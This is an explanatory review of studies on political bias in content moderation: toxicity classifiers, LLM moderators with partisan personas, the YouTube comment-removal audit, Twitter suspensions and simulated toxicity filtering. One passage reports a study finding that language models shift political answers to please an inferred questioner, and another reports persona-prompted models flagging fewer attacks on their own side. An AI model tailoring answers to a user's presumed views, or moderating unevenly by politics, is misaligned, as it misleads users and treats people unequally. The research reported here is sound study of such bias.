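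The most useful comparison for measuring political bias is between groups with the same status. The paper includes liberals, conservatives, Democrats and Republicans in its list of 125, but its text doesn't give separate scores for attacks on each. It therefore provides good evidence that systems treat political targets differently from racial ones, but almost no evidence about whether they favour a party.

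### Kind words about Republicans

The positive sentences, such as "All [group] are great people", give some idea of false positives. Five of the seven systems gave these sentences an average score below 0.02 for groups with neutral names. Perspective API and Mistral's endpoint averaged about 0.1.

Positive sentences about Republicans averaged above 0.1 on Mistral's endpoint, and Perspective's results were similar. An average score doesn't show how many sentences would be wrongly flagged. If the average was exactly 0.1, at most 16% of the sentences could have reached the endpoint's cut-off of 0.629, and the true share might be close to zero. The score isn't evidence of partisan bias without a figure for Democrats. Sentences about blind people and white-collar workers also averaged above 0.1, which suggests a cause other than politics.

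The systems disagreed far more about the extreme right. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02 and 0.03. Scores for "alt-right members" ranged from 0.000 on GPT-4o to 0.957 on Mistral's endpoint. Fasching and Lelkes discuss the high scores for white nationalists as false positives, but a platform that bans praise for hate groups would want to flag "All white nationalists are great people", so under that rule OpenAI's low score would be the error.

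Positive sentences about "commies" averaged less than 0.035 across the seven systems. Mistral's endpoint must therefore have scored them below 0.245, even if the other six all gave zero, compared with 0.957 for "alt-right members". This is a real difference between a left-wing and a right-wing label, but the two aren't direct counterparts. The alt-right overlaps with white nationalism, so it comes closer to what hate-speech rules cover.

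### Swapping politicians' names

Comments are often about one politician rather than a whole party. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, tested whether a politician's name changes how models read a sentence. The models had to decide whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative towards the person named.

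The researchers selected 450 sentences from European news, 150 of each kind, that would still make sense with a different politician's name. In one of their examples, X "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". They put each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence and ran the results through seven language models in six languages, which produced almost 25 million judgments.

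Since only the name changes, a consistent model should give the same answer every time. The researchers measured departures from this with entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of labels is. If p is the share of names that receive a given label, the entropy for one sentence is

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over the three labels. It is zero when every name gets the same label. If 80% of names get "positive" and 20% get "neutral", it is 0.72 (with logarithms to base 2). The inconsistency of a model in one language is the average of H over all the sentences.

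Every model was inconsistent in every language. Inconsistency has no direction, however. A model that favours the left and one that favours the right could have exactly the same value, so the researchers also compared average sentiment by political alignment. The models generally read the sentences as more positive when the name belonged to someone on the left, centre-left or centre, and more negative for the right and far right. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and larger models showed it more strongly than smaller ones from the same family. (For GPT-4o-mini, the published statistical tests are identical in English and Chinese, so one set is probably a copying error.)

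On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score was −0.23 for Donald Trump, −0.28 for Marine Le Pen and +0.12 for Jacinda Ardern. Adolf Hitler scored −0.81 and Joseph Stalin −0.34, so bad reputations also lower the scores of politicians on the left.

Men make up 75% of the politicians but about 90% of those on the far right, so some of the apparent political bias could be gender bias. To check, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician's name with an invented one of the same gender, birth year and country. The differences between alignments largely disappeared, so most of the original effect came from what the models had learned about the real people. Women's names still scored slightly higher than men's (+0.03 against −0.01), and Russian names such as Vladimir tended to score lower. The replacement also made the models slightly more accurate in most cases, which suggests that what they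 had learned about the politicians had been causing errors.

The researchers did not test hate speech or offensive language, so their results don't show whether these models would moderate comments in favour of the left. The effect could go either way. Suppose a model associates Le Pen's name with negative sentiment and has to classify the comment "Le Pen is a disgrace". The model might rate the comment as more hostile because of her name and flag it, which would protect her more than other politicians. Or it might treat the comment as a fair description and let it pass, which would protect her less.

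### Further training on partisan text

Target swaps can reveal unequal treatment, but they don't explain why it occurs. In an older experiment, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) deliberately introduced a political slant. They tested whether partisan pretraining text could affect a classifier even when the labelled examples stayed the same.

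Researchers started with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and made four versions by training it further on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning ones, after filtering out text that looked hateful. They then fine-tuned all four on the same labelled hate speech. In most cases the further training shifted the model's political leaning only modestly, but the left-leaning Reddit text moved its score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

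Overall performance hardly changed. Balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless posts equal weight, ranged from 88.3% to 88.8%. The differences were larger for some of the groups under attack:

| Further training on | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
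| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Both left-leaning versions did better on hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, by about one to two percentage points. Feng and colleagues also conclude that the right-leaning versions were better at recognising hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. The table supports this for white people, but only by a small margin. For men, one right-leaning version scored highest and the other lowest.

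These differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for the separate groups. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a version missed more attacks on a group or wrongly flagged more harmless posts about it. None of the targets was a party or ideology. The experiment does establish a possible source of bias that careful labelling wouldn't prevent, because the slant was in the model before it saw any labels.

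Feng and colleagues suggest combining the partisan versions. Their combined classifier reached an F1 of 83.6, against 81.8 for the best single version. But combining classifiers usually helps whatever their politics, so without a comparison with four non-partisan versions combined the same way, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the mixture of viewpoints.

### Models that play the left and the right

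An operator can introduce a slant into a current language model without any training, by writing it into the prompt. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* measured how strong a slant this could produce in the moderation of hate speech against political groups.

The researchers began with 200,000 personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a "socialist advocate" who opposes free trade. Each model answered the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz about political views, while playing each persona. For each model, the researchers picked the 200 personas whose answers were furthest to the economic left and the 200 furthest to the right.

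The models played these 400 personas and judged 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The dataset's creators had labelled all 688 as hateful, so the share of posts a model flags is its accuracy, and every post it doesn't flag is a false negative. The experiment can't measure false positives because the set contains no harmless posts.

The study compares left and right personas with an odds ratio. The odds of a flag are the share of posts flagged divided by the share not flagged. When Llama 3.1 70B judged attacks on liberals, its left personas flagged 69.6% and its right personas 51.0%, so the odds ratio is

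(0.696 / 0.304) / (0.510 / 0.490) ≈ 2.2.

A ratio of 1 means that both sides flag equally often. The left personas flag more when the ratio is above 1, and the right personas flag more when it is below 1. Here the ratio is 2.2, which means that the left personas flagged about 1.4 times as many posts as the right personas, not 2.2 times as many.

In the table, each pair of percentages gives the flag rate for left personas and then for right personas, followed by the odds ratio (OR).

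| Target of the post | Llama 3.1 8B | OR | Qwen2.5 32B | OR | Llama 3.1 70B | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 / 47.9 | 2.14 | 54.0 / 37.3 | 1.98 | 69.6 / 51.0 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 65.0 / 43.0 | 2.47 | 51.1 / 39.0 | 1.63 | 68.8 / 55.0 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 54.8 / 41.5 | 1.71 | 49.8 / 44.4 | 1.24 | 64.9 / 49.0 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 60.5 / 42.0 | 2.12 | 48.4 / 35.1 | 1.74 | 61.2 / 41.4 | 2.23 |
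| Right-wingers | 56.6 / 42.5 | 1.76 | 44.1 / 50.4 | 0.78 | 63.1 / 75.9 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 51.2 / 40.6 | 1.54 | 45.1 / 51.4 | 0.78 | 55.5 / 68.0 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 56.2 / 42.0 | 1.77 | 43.4 / 50.9 | 0.74 | 53.9 / 61.6 | 0.73 |
| All posts | 60.1 / 42.7 | 2.02 | 48.7 / 39.6 | 1.45 | 62.8 / 50.5 | 1.65 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more of the attacks on every group than right-wing personas did, including attacks on Republicans and conservatives. In Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, left-wing and right-wing personas each flagged more of the attacks on their own side.

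In the bottom row, the left personas look stricter in all three models, though for the two larger ones this is mostly because of which posts were chosen. Qwen's figures are only consistent if about 70% or more of the posts attacked the left, and left personas flag those posts most readily. When attacks on Democrats and Republicans are weighted equally, Llama 3.1 70B's left and right personas flagged 60% and 59% of posts, and Qwen's flagged 47% and 48%. Only the 8B model still shows a clear difference in strictness, at 53% and 41%.

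To isolate the partisan effect, one can subtract the flag rate for attacks on Republicans from the rate for attacks on Democrats:

| Democrats minus Republicans (points) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left personas | +3.6 | +4.7 | +9.4 |
| Right personas | +0.9 | −7.0 | −19.0 |
| Change from right to left | 2.7 | 11.7 | 28.4 |

The first two rows are hard to interpret on their own because the posts about Democrats may be more or less vicious than those about Republicans. The last row avoids this problem because both sets of personas judged the same posts. Changing the persona from right to left shifted Llama 3.1 70B's relative treatment of the two parties by 28 points, about ten times the shift in the 8B model.

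The University of Queensland (2026), where the researchers work, attributes the stronger partisanship to model size. Gianluca Demartini, one of the researchers, said that more capable models encode ideological "in-groups" more distinctly. That fits the results, but there are only three models, and Qwen comes from a different family. The two Llama models are also hard to compare because each had its own set of personas, chosen for their extreme answers, so the larger model may have been given more extreme personas. The university also describes the posts as "criticism" of the in-group, but people had labelled them as hateful, so it is unknown whether the personas would also suppress fair criticism of their own side.

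An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. On 10,000 posts from a general hate-speech dataset, Llama 3.1 70B was 78.0% accurate without a persona and 78.3% accurate on average with one. On those posts, personas from the same corner of the political compass agreed with each other only slightly more than with other personas (kappa 0.88 versus 0.84). On the political posts, agreement was lower and the gap was wider (0.58 versus 0.41).

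The instructions help explain the size of these effects, because the prompt told the model that its whole analysis must reflect the persona's "values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content". A model that protected the persona's side was therefore following the prompt. The results are relevant to operators who ask a model to judge posts from a particular community's point of view, but they don't show how the same model leans without a persona. The researchers did not report a persona-free result for the political posts, so Llama 3.1 70B might treat attacks on both parties alike by default, or it might already resemble one set of personas.

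Leaving out the persona may not reveal a model's natural leaning, either. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models' answers to political survey questions moved sharply to the right when the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, but hardly moved when it presented them as a progressive Democrat. One explanation is that the models already assume a left-leaning questioner and answer to please that person. The study concerns opinions, not moderation, but a target-swap test could check for the same effect by running each pair of comments with different descriptions of the platform or person requesting the judgment.

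## Comment removal under left-leaning and right-leaning YouTube videos

Tests on saved comments show how a classifier behaves, but not what a platform removes. In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) tried to measure removal by tracking 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos. They found that comments under right-leaning videos disappeared much more often, but the gap vanished when they compared comments that were similar in other ways. The data are from 2018, but researchers still cite the study as evidence that moderation is politically neutral.

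### Removal rates before matching

Jiang and colleagues started from videos that two fact-checking sites, Snopes and PolitiFact, had examined. They downloaded the comments in January 2018 and again in June, and counted a comment as moderated if it was in the first download but not the second. About 3.2% of the comments, or 2,700, had disappeared.

The researchers classified each video's political leaning using existing scores for 19,000 websites. The scores run from −1, for a site that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to 1, for a site that only Republicans shared. The researchers used Google Search to match the websites to YouTube channels. A video counts as right-leaning if its channel's website scores above zero and left-leaning if below zero. The 258 videos came from 91 channels.

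Under left-leaning videos, 2.35% of comments disappeared, compared with 4.20% under right-leaning ones. The rates therefore don't satisfy independence, which requires them to be equal. But comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swearing, and the videos had more dislikes and more often failed a fact-check. Any of these differences could lead to more removals under a politically neutral rule.

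### Propensity matching

Jiang and colleagues controlled for 14 variables:

| Kind | Variables |
|---|---|
| Words in the comment (present or absent) | Swearing, including slurs; laughter; emoji; accusations of falsehood, such as "lie"; government offices, such as "mayor"; American places; other countries; personal words, such as "your" |
| Reactions to the video (four levels each) | Views; like rate; dislike rate |
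| Other (two values each) | Extreme or centrist channel; true or false video; comment posted before or after the fact-check |

These can combine in 4³ × 2¹¹ = 131,072 ways, which is more than the number of comments, so many comments would have no exact match. Propensity scoring condenses the variables into one number, the probability that a comment with characteristics x is under a right-leaning video:

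e(x) = P(right-leaning video | x).

The procedure is as follows:

1. Fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, that predicts the video's side from the 14 variables. This gives every comment a score.
2. For each comment, find the two comments with the closest scores under the other side's videos.
3. Use what happened to those two as an estimate of what would have happened to the comment under the other side's videos.
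4. Average the differences, and repeat the calculation on random resamples of the data to get a confidence interval.

Suppose a comment with a score of 0.70 disappeared from under a right-leaning video. Its closest matches under left-leaning videos have scores of 0.69 and 0.71, and one of them disappeared. The estimated effect for this comment is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The matches may look quite different from the comment, but if the regression is accurate, the 14 variables will be equally common on both sides among comments with the same score.

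| | Left-leaning videos | Right-leaning videos | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before matching | 2.35% | 4.20% | 1.85 |
| After matching | 2.51% | 2.52% | 0.01 (−0.17 to 0.16) |

Jiang and colleagues presented these results again in 2020 and concluded that independence fails but separation, which allows for differences in the comments, holds. Strictly, their tests only failed to reject separation.

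### Which variables can justify a removal

Separation normally compares comments that human labellers consider equally offensive. Nobody labelled these comments, so the 14 variables took the place of labels. The 2020 paper calls these variables "justifiable", which makes sense for slurs but not for everything in the table. Jiang and colleagues chose the eight word categories because they predicted removal, not because YouTube's rules prohibited those words.

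Mentioning Texas, Mexico or a mayor breaks no rule. YouTube's software could wrongly remove harmless comments about immigration because they name other countries. If such comments were more common under right-leaning videos, matching on country names would make those removals look justified. The controls could therefore hide the kind of topic bias that Wiegand and colleagues found in a classifier that flagged harmless tweets about football.

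The swearing variable is also crude, since a mild swearword counts the same as a racial slur. Using it assumes that swearing justifies removal equally on every topic. If YouTube removed 10% of comments about guns that contained swearing but 5% of such comments about health care, and gun videos were mostly right-leaning, the result would look like a left-right bias. An opposite difference on another topic could cancel out this apparent bias. The audit had no topic labels, so it can't separate these cases.

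Controlling for dislikes could make comment removals that result from attacks on a channel seem justified. When YouTube made dislike counts private in 2021, it said it wanted to reduce "dislike attacks", in which people work to drive up a video's dislikes. People who attack a channel this way may also report the comments under its videos, leading to removals.

A comment can be harmless even if the video above it is false or the channel is extreme. After matching, 3.32% of comments under false videos disappeared, compared with 1.17% under true ones. If the higher rate includes harmless comments, it will affect right-leaning videos more, because more of them were false. Jiang and colleagues regard stricter moderation under false videos as consistent with YouTube's guidelines, but someone who thinks a comment should be judged by its own words would consider it unequal treatment.

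Adding the controls in stages would help with this disagreement. The published estimate adds all 14 variables at once. Controlling only for offensive wording first would show how much of the original gap remained before the video's characteristics were added.

### The video's side and the commenter's side

People also comment on videos they disagree with. Suppose that 70% of the comments under each side's videos come from that side's supporters, and that YouTube removes 3% of conservatives' comments and 2% of liberals'. The removal rate is then 2.7% under right-leaning videos and 2.3% under left-leaning ones, so a one-point gap between commenters produces only a 0.4-point gap between videos. With this mix of commenters, the audit's confidence interval would still allow a gap between commenters of about 0.4 points in either direction.

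Channel owners can make the problem worse by deleting comments under their own videos. Justin Huang, a marketing researcher interviewed in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024), described a study of more than a hundred Reddit communities in which volunteer moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. He said that YouTube's channel owners have similar control over their comment sections. If owners on both sides deleted their opponents' comments at the same rate, the removal totals under left-leaning and right-leaning videos would match, even though every commenter's chance of removal depended on politics.

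### Who deleted the comments

A comment may be missing because YouTube's software, a YouTube moderator, the channel owner or the commenter removed it. Suppose YouTube removes 1.5% of comments under left-leaning videos and 2.0% under right-leaning ones, while owners and commenters delete another 1.0% under left-leaning videos and 0.5% under right-leaning ones. In both groups 2.5% of comments are missing, so the audit would find no difference, even though YouTube's removal rate is a third higher under right-leaning videos.

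Jiang and colleagues responded to this objection with a simulation. They assumed that commenters had deleted a given share of the missing comments themselves, dropped that share at random, and repeated the analysis. The result for left and right held for every share up to 50%. However, dropping comments at random lowers both sides' rates in the same proportion, so equal rates stay roughly equal. The simulation doesn't cover the key case of self-deletion differing by side. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a constant rate of self-deletion is too simple.

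*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a later study of Twitter, gives some idea of how uncertain disappearance is as a measure. It rechecked tweets from September 2022 five months later. Of the hateful tweets, 20.4% had gone, but Twitter had suspended the accounts behind only 8.6%. Either Twitter or its users could have caused the remaining disappearances, which were more than half of the total.

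The YouTube audit also missed every comment that was already gone in January 2018. Software can act as soon as someone posts a comment, so the audit probably missed much of the automated moderation and captured more of the slower decisions by people. The audit is therefore weaker evidence about classifiers than its size suggests.

### How much the null result rules out

The confidence interval looks narrow. It excludes differences larger than 0.17 percentage points, or about 7% of the matched removal rate. A smaller difference could still exist, since failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that the two rates are equal.

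The interval is probably too narrow, because it appears to have been calculated as if every comment were independent, but comments on the same channel share an owner and an audience. If a few right-leaning channels in the data are unusually strict, having thousands of comments under their videos doesn't increase the number of channels sampled.

In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026. Treating each hourly count as independent gave seemingly overwhelming evidence that one side's videos reached fewer people (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰). When they compared accounts instead, they found no significant difference on any of their three topics. When they assigned sides to accounts at random, so that no real effect could exist, the hourly method still produced a significant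 difference 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the account method.

A rough correction for the YouTube audit uses the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of comments per channel, about 924 on average, and ρ is the share of the variation in removal that lies between channels. If ρ is 0.01, the design effect is about 10, which makes the interval about three times as wide, or roughly half a percentage point in each direction. That interval would be consistent with a removal rate of 2.5% on one side and 3.0% on the other. A ρ of 0.01 is not extreme, since it means that channels' removal rates typically differ from the average by about 1.6 percentage points.

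The audit's robustness checks also suggest that the result is fragile. When Jiang and colleagues left out channels with partisan scores close to zero, the null result disappeared, and the direction of the bias depended on the cut-off. They argue that such mixed results still don't support claims of an anti-conservative bias. That's fair, but the reversals also suggest that the answer depends on a small number of channels. When they instead changed the definition of an extreme channel, one cut-off produced a significant gap of 0.37 points. They call this gap practically minimal, though it is about 15% of the matched removal rate.

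The result was more stable in other checks. Replacing the word lists with a widely used alternative made little difference, and so did assuming that the fact-checkers were slightly biased. The result changed only when the researchers assumed a strong bias. For example, when they assumed that fact-checkers were very unfair to right-leaning videos, the corrected analysis showed that moderation was also unfair to those videos.

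An average of zero can also conceal gaps in opposite directions. Separation requires equal rates at every propensity score, not just on average. Both matched rates are about 2.5%, although 3.2% of all comments disappeared, and this offers a clue. Right-leaning videos have 47.2% of the comments. If every comment counts equally in the averages, then

0.528 × 2.35% + 0.472 × a = 2.51%, which gives a ≈ 2.7%, and

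0.472 × 4.20% + 0.528 × b = 2.52%, which gives b ≈ 1.0%.

Here a is the removal rate among the left-side matches for comments under right-leaning videos, and b is the rate among the right-side matches for comments under left-leaning videos. Comments under right-leaning videos were therefore removed more often than their matches (4.2% against 2.7%), and so were comments under left-leaning videos (2.35% against 1.0%). The two gaps cancel out almost exactly. If the procedure instead dropped or reweighted some comments, this calculation doesn't apply, but then the equal rates apply to a group with fewer removals than the full dataset.

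### Unequal suspensions on Twitter

A much larger gap appeared on Twitter after the 2020 presidential election. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* by Mosleh and four colleagues, who sampled 9,000 users from October 2020. Half had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

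The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The researchers measured quality using eight professional fact-checkers' ratings of 60 sites. Because critics might suspect fact-checkers of liberal bias, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the difference remained. It remained even when only Republicans rated the sites, according to MIT Sloan.

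The balanced panels improve on fact-checkers' labels because neither party can decide the ratings by outnumbering the other. Their ratings show that the two groups behaved differently, but not that Twitter suspended people for sharing low-quality news. Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?*, notes that the conservative users also had a higher estimated likelihood of being bots, which is another possible reason for suspension. To test separation, one would compare suspension rates between Trump and Biden supporters who had shared equally low-quality news and were equally likely to be bots.

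Mosleh and colleagues claim only that unequal suspensions are not, by themselves, evidence of bias. They accept that their analysis doesn't rule bias out.

A neutral rule against unreliable news would probably affect conservatives more, while one against toxic language might affect liberals more. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* found that conservatives shared lower-quality news on all seven platforms it examined. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) found that liberals were more likely to share messages from members of Congress that a standard classifier rated as toxic.

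The gap can also vary by topic, so a gap between the parties on one topic may not apply to another. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examines Community Notes, the corrections that users of X write for misleading posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Republicans wrote 70% of the posts that received published notes, but the share ranged from 64% on the economy to 82% on health. These figures don't account for how much each party posts about each topic, and a note doesn't remove a post.

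### What researchers can no longer observe

Nobody appears to have repeated the YouTube comparison with recent data, and recent research on removal has examined different questions. In the Twitter study, people labeled 540,000 tweets, so it measured offensiveness much better than the YouTube audit did, but it didn't compare political sides. Hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than others, and even that difference was uncertain. If removal on YouTube was as weakly related to hate speech, controlling for offensive wording would explain little of a removal gap between left-leaning and right-leaning videos.

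*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) examined Arabic posts that Facebook had removed during the Palestine-Israel conflict. For almost 30% of them, none of the ten Arab annotators saw a violation of Facebook's rules. This suggests many mistakes, but the figure is a share of removed posts, so it isn't a false-positive rate. To find out whether one side's harmless posts were more likely to be removed, researchers would also need the posts that Facebook left up and the other side's posts.

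Most researchers see only the comments that have not been removed. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) collected 1.29 million comments from liberal channels and 560,000 from conservative ones about a month after they were posted. It suggests that moderation may explain part of the imbalance. At the 2018 audit's raw rates, however, removals would change the ratio by only about 2%. Faster removals could have a larger effect, but data collected this way would not show them.

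Data access has also worsened. The Twitter study used all 375 million public tweets from one day, collected before Elon Musk bought the platform. X has since restricted researchers' access and raised its fees, and Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, as Macpherson notes. On YouTube, outsiders can no longer see the dislike counts that Jiang and colleagues used as a control.

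Google's *derived metrics policy* also requires developers who download YouTube comments to refresh or delete the text within 30 days. Anyone bound by that rule couldn't keep comments from January to compare with those in June. Developers with Google's approval may keep measures derived from the text, such as sentiment scores, for up to 36 months. They could score comments immediately and check later which ones were no longer there, but by then they couldn't check the scores against the original wording.

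Some Reddit communities publish better records of comment moderation. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) used public moderation logs that list 5,685 comment removals and 3,374 approvals separately from other actions. To create similar records on YouTube, Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the site hide each removed comment behind a notice. Anyone who clicked on the notice could read the comment, without its author's name, and see which rule it broke. The notice could also state whether YouTube or the channel owner had removed the comment and whether software had flagged it.

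## Removing political tweets by toxicity score

Outsiders can rarely see which comments a platform removes, but they can simulate removal by deleting comments with high toxicity scores from a saved collection and studying what remains. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2026; first released in 2024) did this with five million political tweets. It found that the remaining tweets differed in content from the full set by more than the number of deletions would suggest. The study can't show a bias against either party, but it helps explain how one rule could affect topics and parties unequally even if the classifier made no mistakes.

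### Five million tweets and three scoring tools

The tweets come from 432,882 American accounts that an earlier team had chosen at random. Habibi and colleagues collected about 400 million tweets from 2014 to early 2022, dropped retweets and non-English tweets, and trained a model to recognise political ones. In a test on 1,000 hand-labelled tweets, the model found 81% of the political tweets, and 87% of the tweets it labelled political were political. They then drew five million political tweets at random.

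The study scored each tweet's toxicity with Perspective API and deleted every tweet that scored above a threshold. It repeated the analysis with Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, whose scores correlated with Perspective's at 0.85 and 0.72, respectively.

| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets deleted | 1% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 10% |

Habibi and colleagues take a score of 0.8 to mean that about 80% of users would call the tweet toxic, but Perspective's scores don't show that. In almost every band of scores, the raters surveyed by Kumar and colleagues found more comments benign than toxic, and even in the highest band they found about as many benign as toxic. Many of the deleted tweets may therefore be acceptable to most readers.

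Twitter had also removed some tweets before the researchers collected the rest. The simulation therefore measures the effect of filtering on top of Twitter's own.

### Measuring the change in what remains

The measure starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A language model trained on tweets turned each one into 768 numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with 768 dimensions. Tweets with similar meanings should be close together. The researchers then compared the cloud of points before and after deletion using the Bhattacharyya distance, a standard measure of how little two distributions overlap:

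D = (1/8)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + (1/2) ln[det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)].

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average positions before and after, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are covariance matrices that describe how the points spread out, and Σ is the average of those two matrices. The determinant, det, condenses a matrix into one number for the overall spread. The first term grows when the centre of the cloud moves, and the second when its spread changes. (The published formula leaves out the logarithm, presumably by mistake. Without it, two identical sets of tweets would be 0.5 apart.)

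With a single dimension, each matrix is a variance. Suppose five tweets about public spending have positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, where −2 supports deep cuts and 2 supports large increases. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 2.

| Tweets deleted | New mean | New variance | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one at 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.003 |
| The one at 2 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.033 |
| The one at −2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.033 |
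| Those at −2 and 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.072 |

Deleting the middle tweet produces a small D, while deleting either extreme tweet produces the same D, about ten times larger. A large D therefore means that the content has changed, but it doesn't indicate which side lost content. Real embedding dimensions also don't have such clear meanings, so nobody could read the political direction of the change directly from them.

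### How large the distortion is

At a threshold of 0.8, D was about 0.07. (The paper's text gives 0.7, but its charts show about 0.07.) Since D is the negative logarithm of the overlap between the two distributions, 0.07 corresponds to an overlap of about 93%. When the researchers deleted the same number of tweets at random, D stayed close to zero.

Comparison with random deletion is a weak test because a random sample keeps the same mix of content, while almost any rule related to meaning will change it. As Habibi and colleagues point out, even a classifier that made no errors would produce some distortion if people discuss certain subjects more abusively than others. The distance therefore doesn't measure bias or error.

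Deleting toxic tweets caused about 20% of the distortion caused by deleting the same number of the most unusual tweets, those furthest from the centre of the cloud. It had about the same effect as deleting every tweet on four topics chosen at random from the 67 that a topic model had found. Those four topics contained 6% of the tweets on average, twice as many as the toxicity rule deleted.

About 96% of the distance came from a narrower spread among the remaining tweets, and only 4% from a shift in the average. Habibi and colleagues interpret the narrower spread as a loss of less common viewpoints. That may be right, but a tweet can also be unusual because of its wording.

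The distance also rose when the researchers used other embedding models, the other two scoring tools, or German and Italian tweets, and when they gave more weight to tweets with more retweets.

### The topics that lose most

The topic model assigned each tweet to one topic, and the researchers named the topics after their most typical words. "Insults", which contained words such as "idiot" and "moron", lost the largest share. Racism and Donald Trump also lost some of the largest shares, and the top 20 included the police, impeachment, protests and Black Lives Matter. Guns, abortion and deportation were not in the top 20.

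A toxicity filter predictably removes many tweets from a topic defined by insults. But the result doesn't depend on that topic, since the distances were virtually identical when the researchers left it out from the start.

The loss of tweets about racism is harder to interpret. People may discuss the subject more abusively, or Perspective may give high scores to harmless tweets that describe racist abuse. Habibi and colleagues link their result to earlier research in which both people and software silenced users who shared their experiences of racism. Without human labels, they can't tell how many of the deleted tweets were harmless descriptions of racist abuse.

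The worst-affected topics lost only around a tenth of their tweets at the 0.8 threshold, so no topic came close to disappearing. If a topic with 2% of all tweets loses a tenth of them while the whole collection shrinks by 3%, its share falls to about 1.9%. The comparison with four deleted topics describes only the size of the distortion.

Habibi and colleagues say that deletion also shifts content within topics, but they don't give figures. They note that if each party wrote half of the tweets on every topic, deleting all of one party's tweets would leave the topic shares unchanged. Much of the change could therefore be within topics.

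### Toxic wording or lost content

The distance might have risen only because the filter removed swearing and insults, as intended. Habibi and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

The researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite every tweet that scored above 0.5 in less toxic language, which lowered the average score of these tweets from 0.71 to 0.26. Replacing toxic tweets with the rewritten versions distorted the collection less than deleting them, so some of the distortion from deletion came from losing content that the rewrites preserved. The advantage of rewriting was smaller at high thresholds, probably because the most toxic tweets contain little except insults.

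Second, they tried to remove toxicity from the embeddings themselves:

1. Compare the embeddings of highly toxic tweets with those of their rewritten versions.
2. Find the ten main directions in which they differ.
3. Remove those directions from every tweet's embedding.
4. Delete the toxic tweets again and recalculate the distance.

The distance was somewhat smaller but still substantial. A variant that removed everything predictable from the toxicity score gave similar results.

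Together, these tests are good evidence that toxic wording isn't the whole cause. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that lost topics are the cause, because the lost content could equally be opinions within a topic. The first two tests also depend on GPT-4o mini to separate wording from meaning, and its rewrites were sometimes poor. The variant avoids the rewrites but relies on Perspective's scores.

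### Rewriting instead of removing

Habibi and colleagues also propose that, instead of removing a toxic tweet, a platform publish a politer version that keeps some of its message. They prompted GPT-4o mini to make minimal changes that preserved each tweet's content, style and tone. The embeddings of the originals and rewrites had an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum.

That similarity is less impressive given that the average for tweets in general was already about 0.7. The published examples show what the similarity score can fail to capture. One tweet accused the Prophet Muhammad of specific crimes, but the rewrite says only that people have described him in various ways, some of them controversial. Another cursed at Trump's voters, and its rewrite reads "I strongly disagree with you." The rewrite of an antisemitic tweet mocking the Auschwitz museum removed the open abuse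 but kept the sarcastic thanks and a Hitler hashtag.

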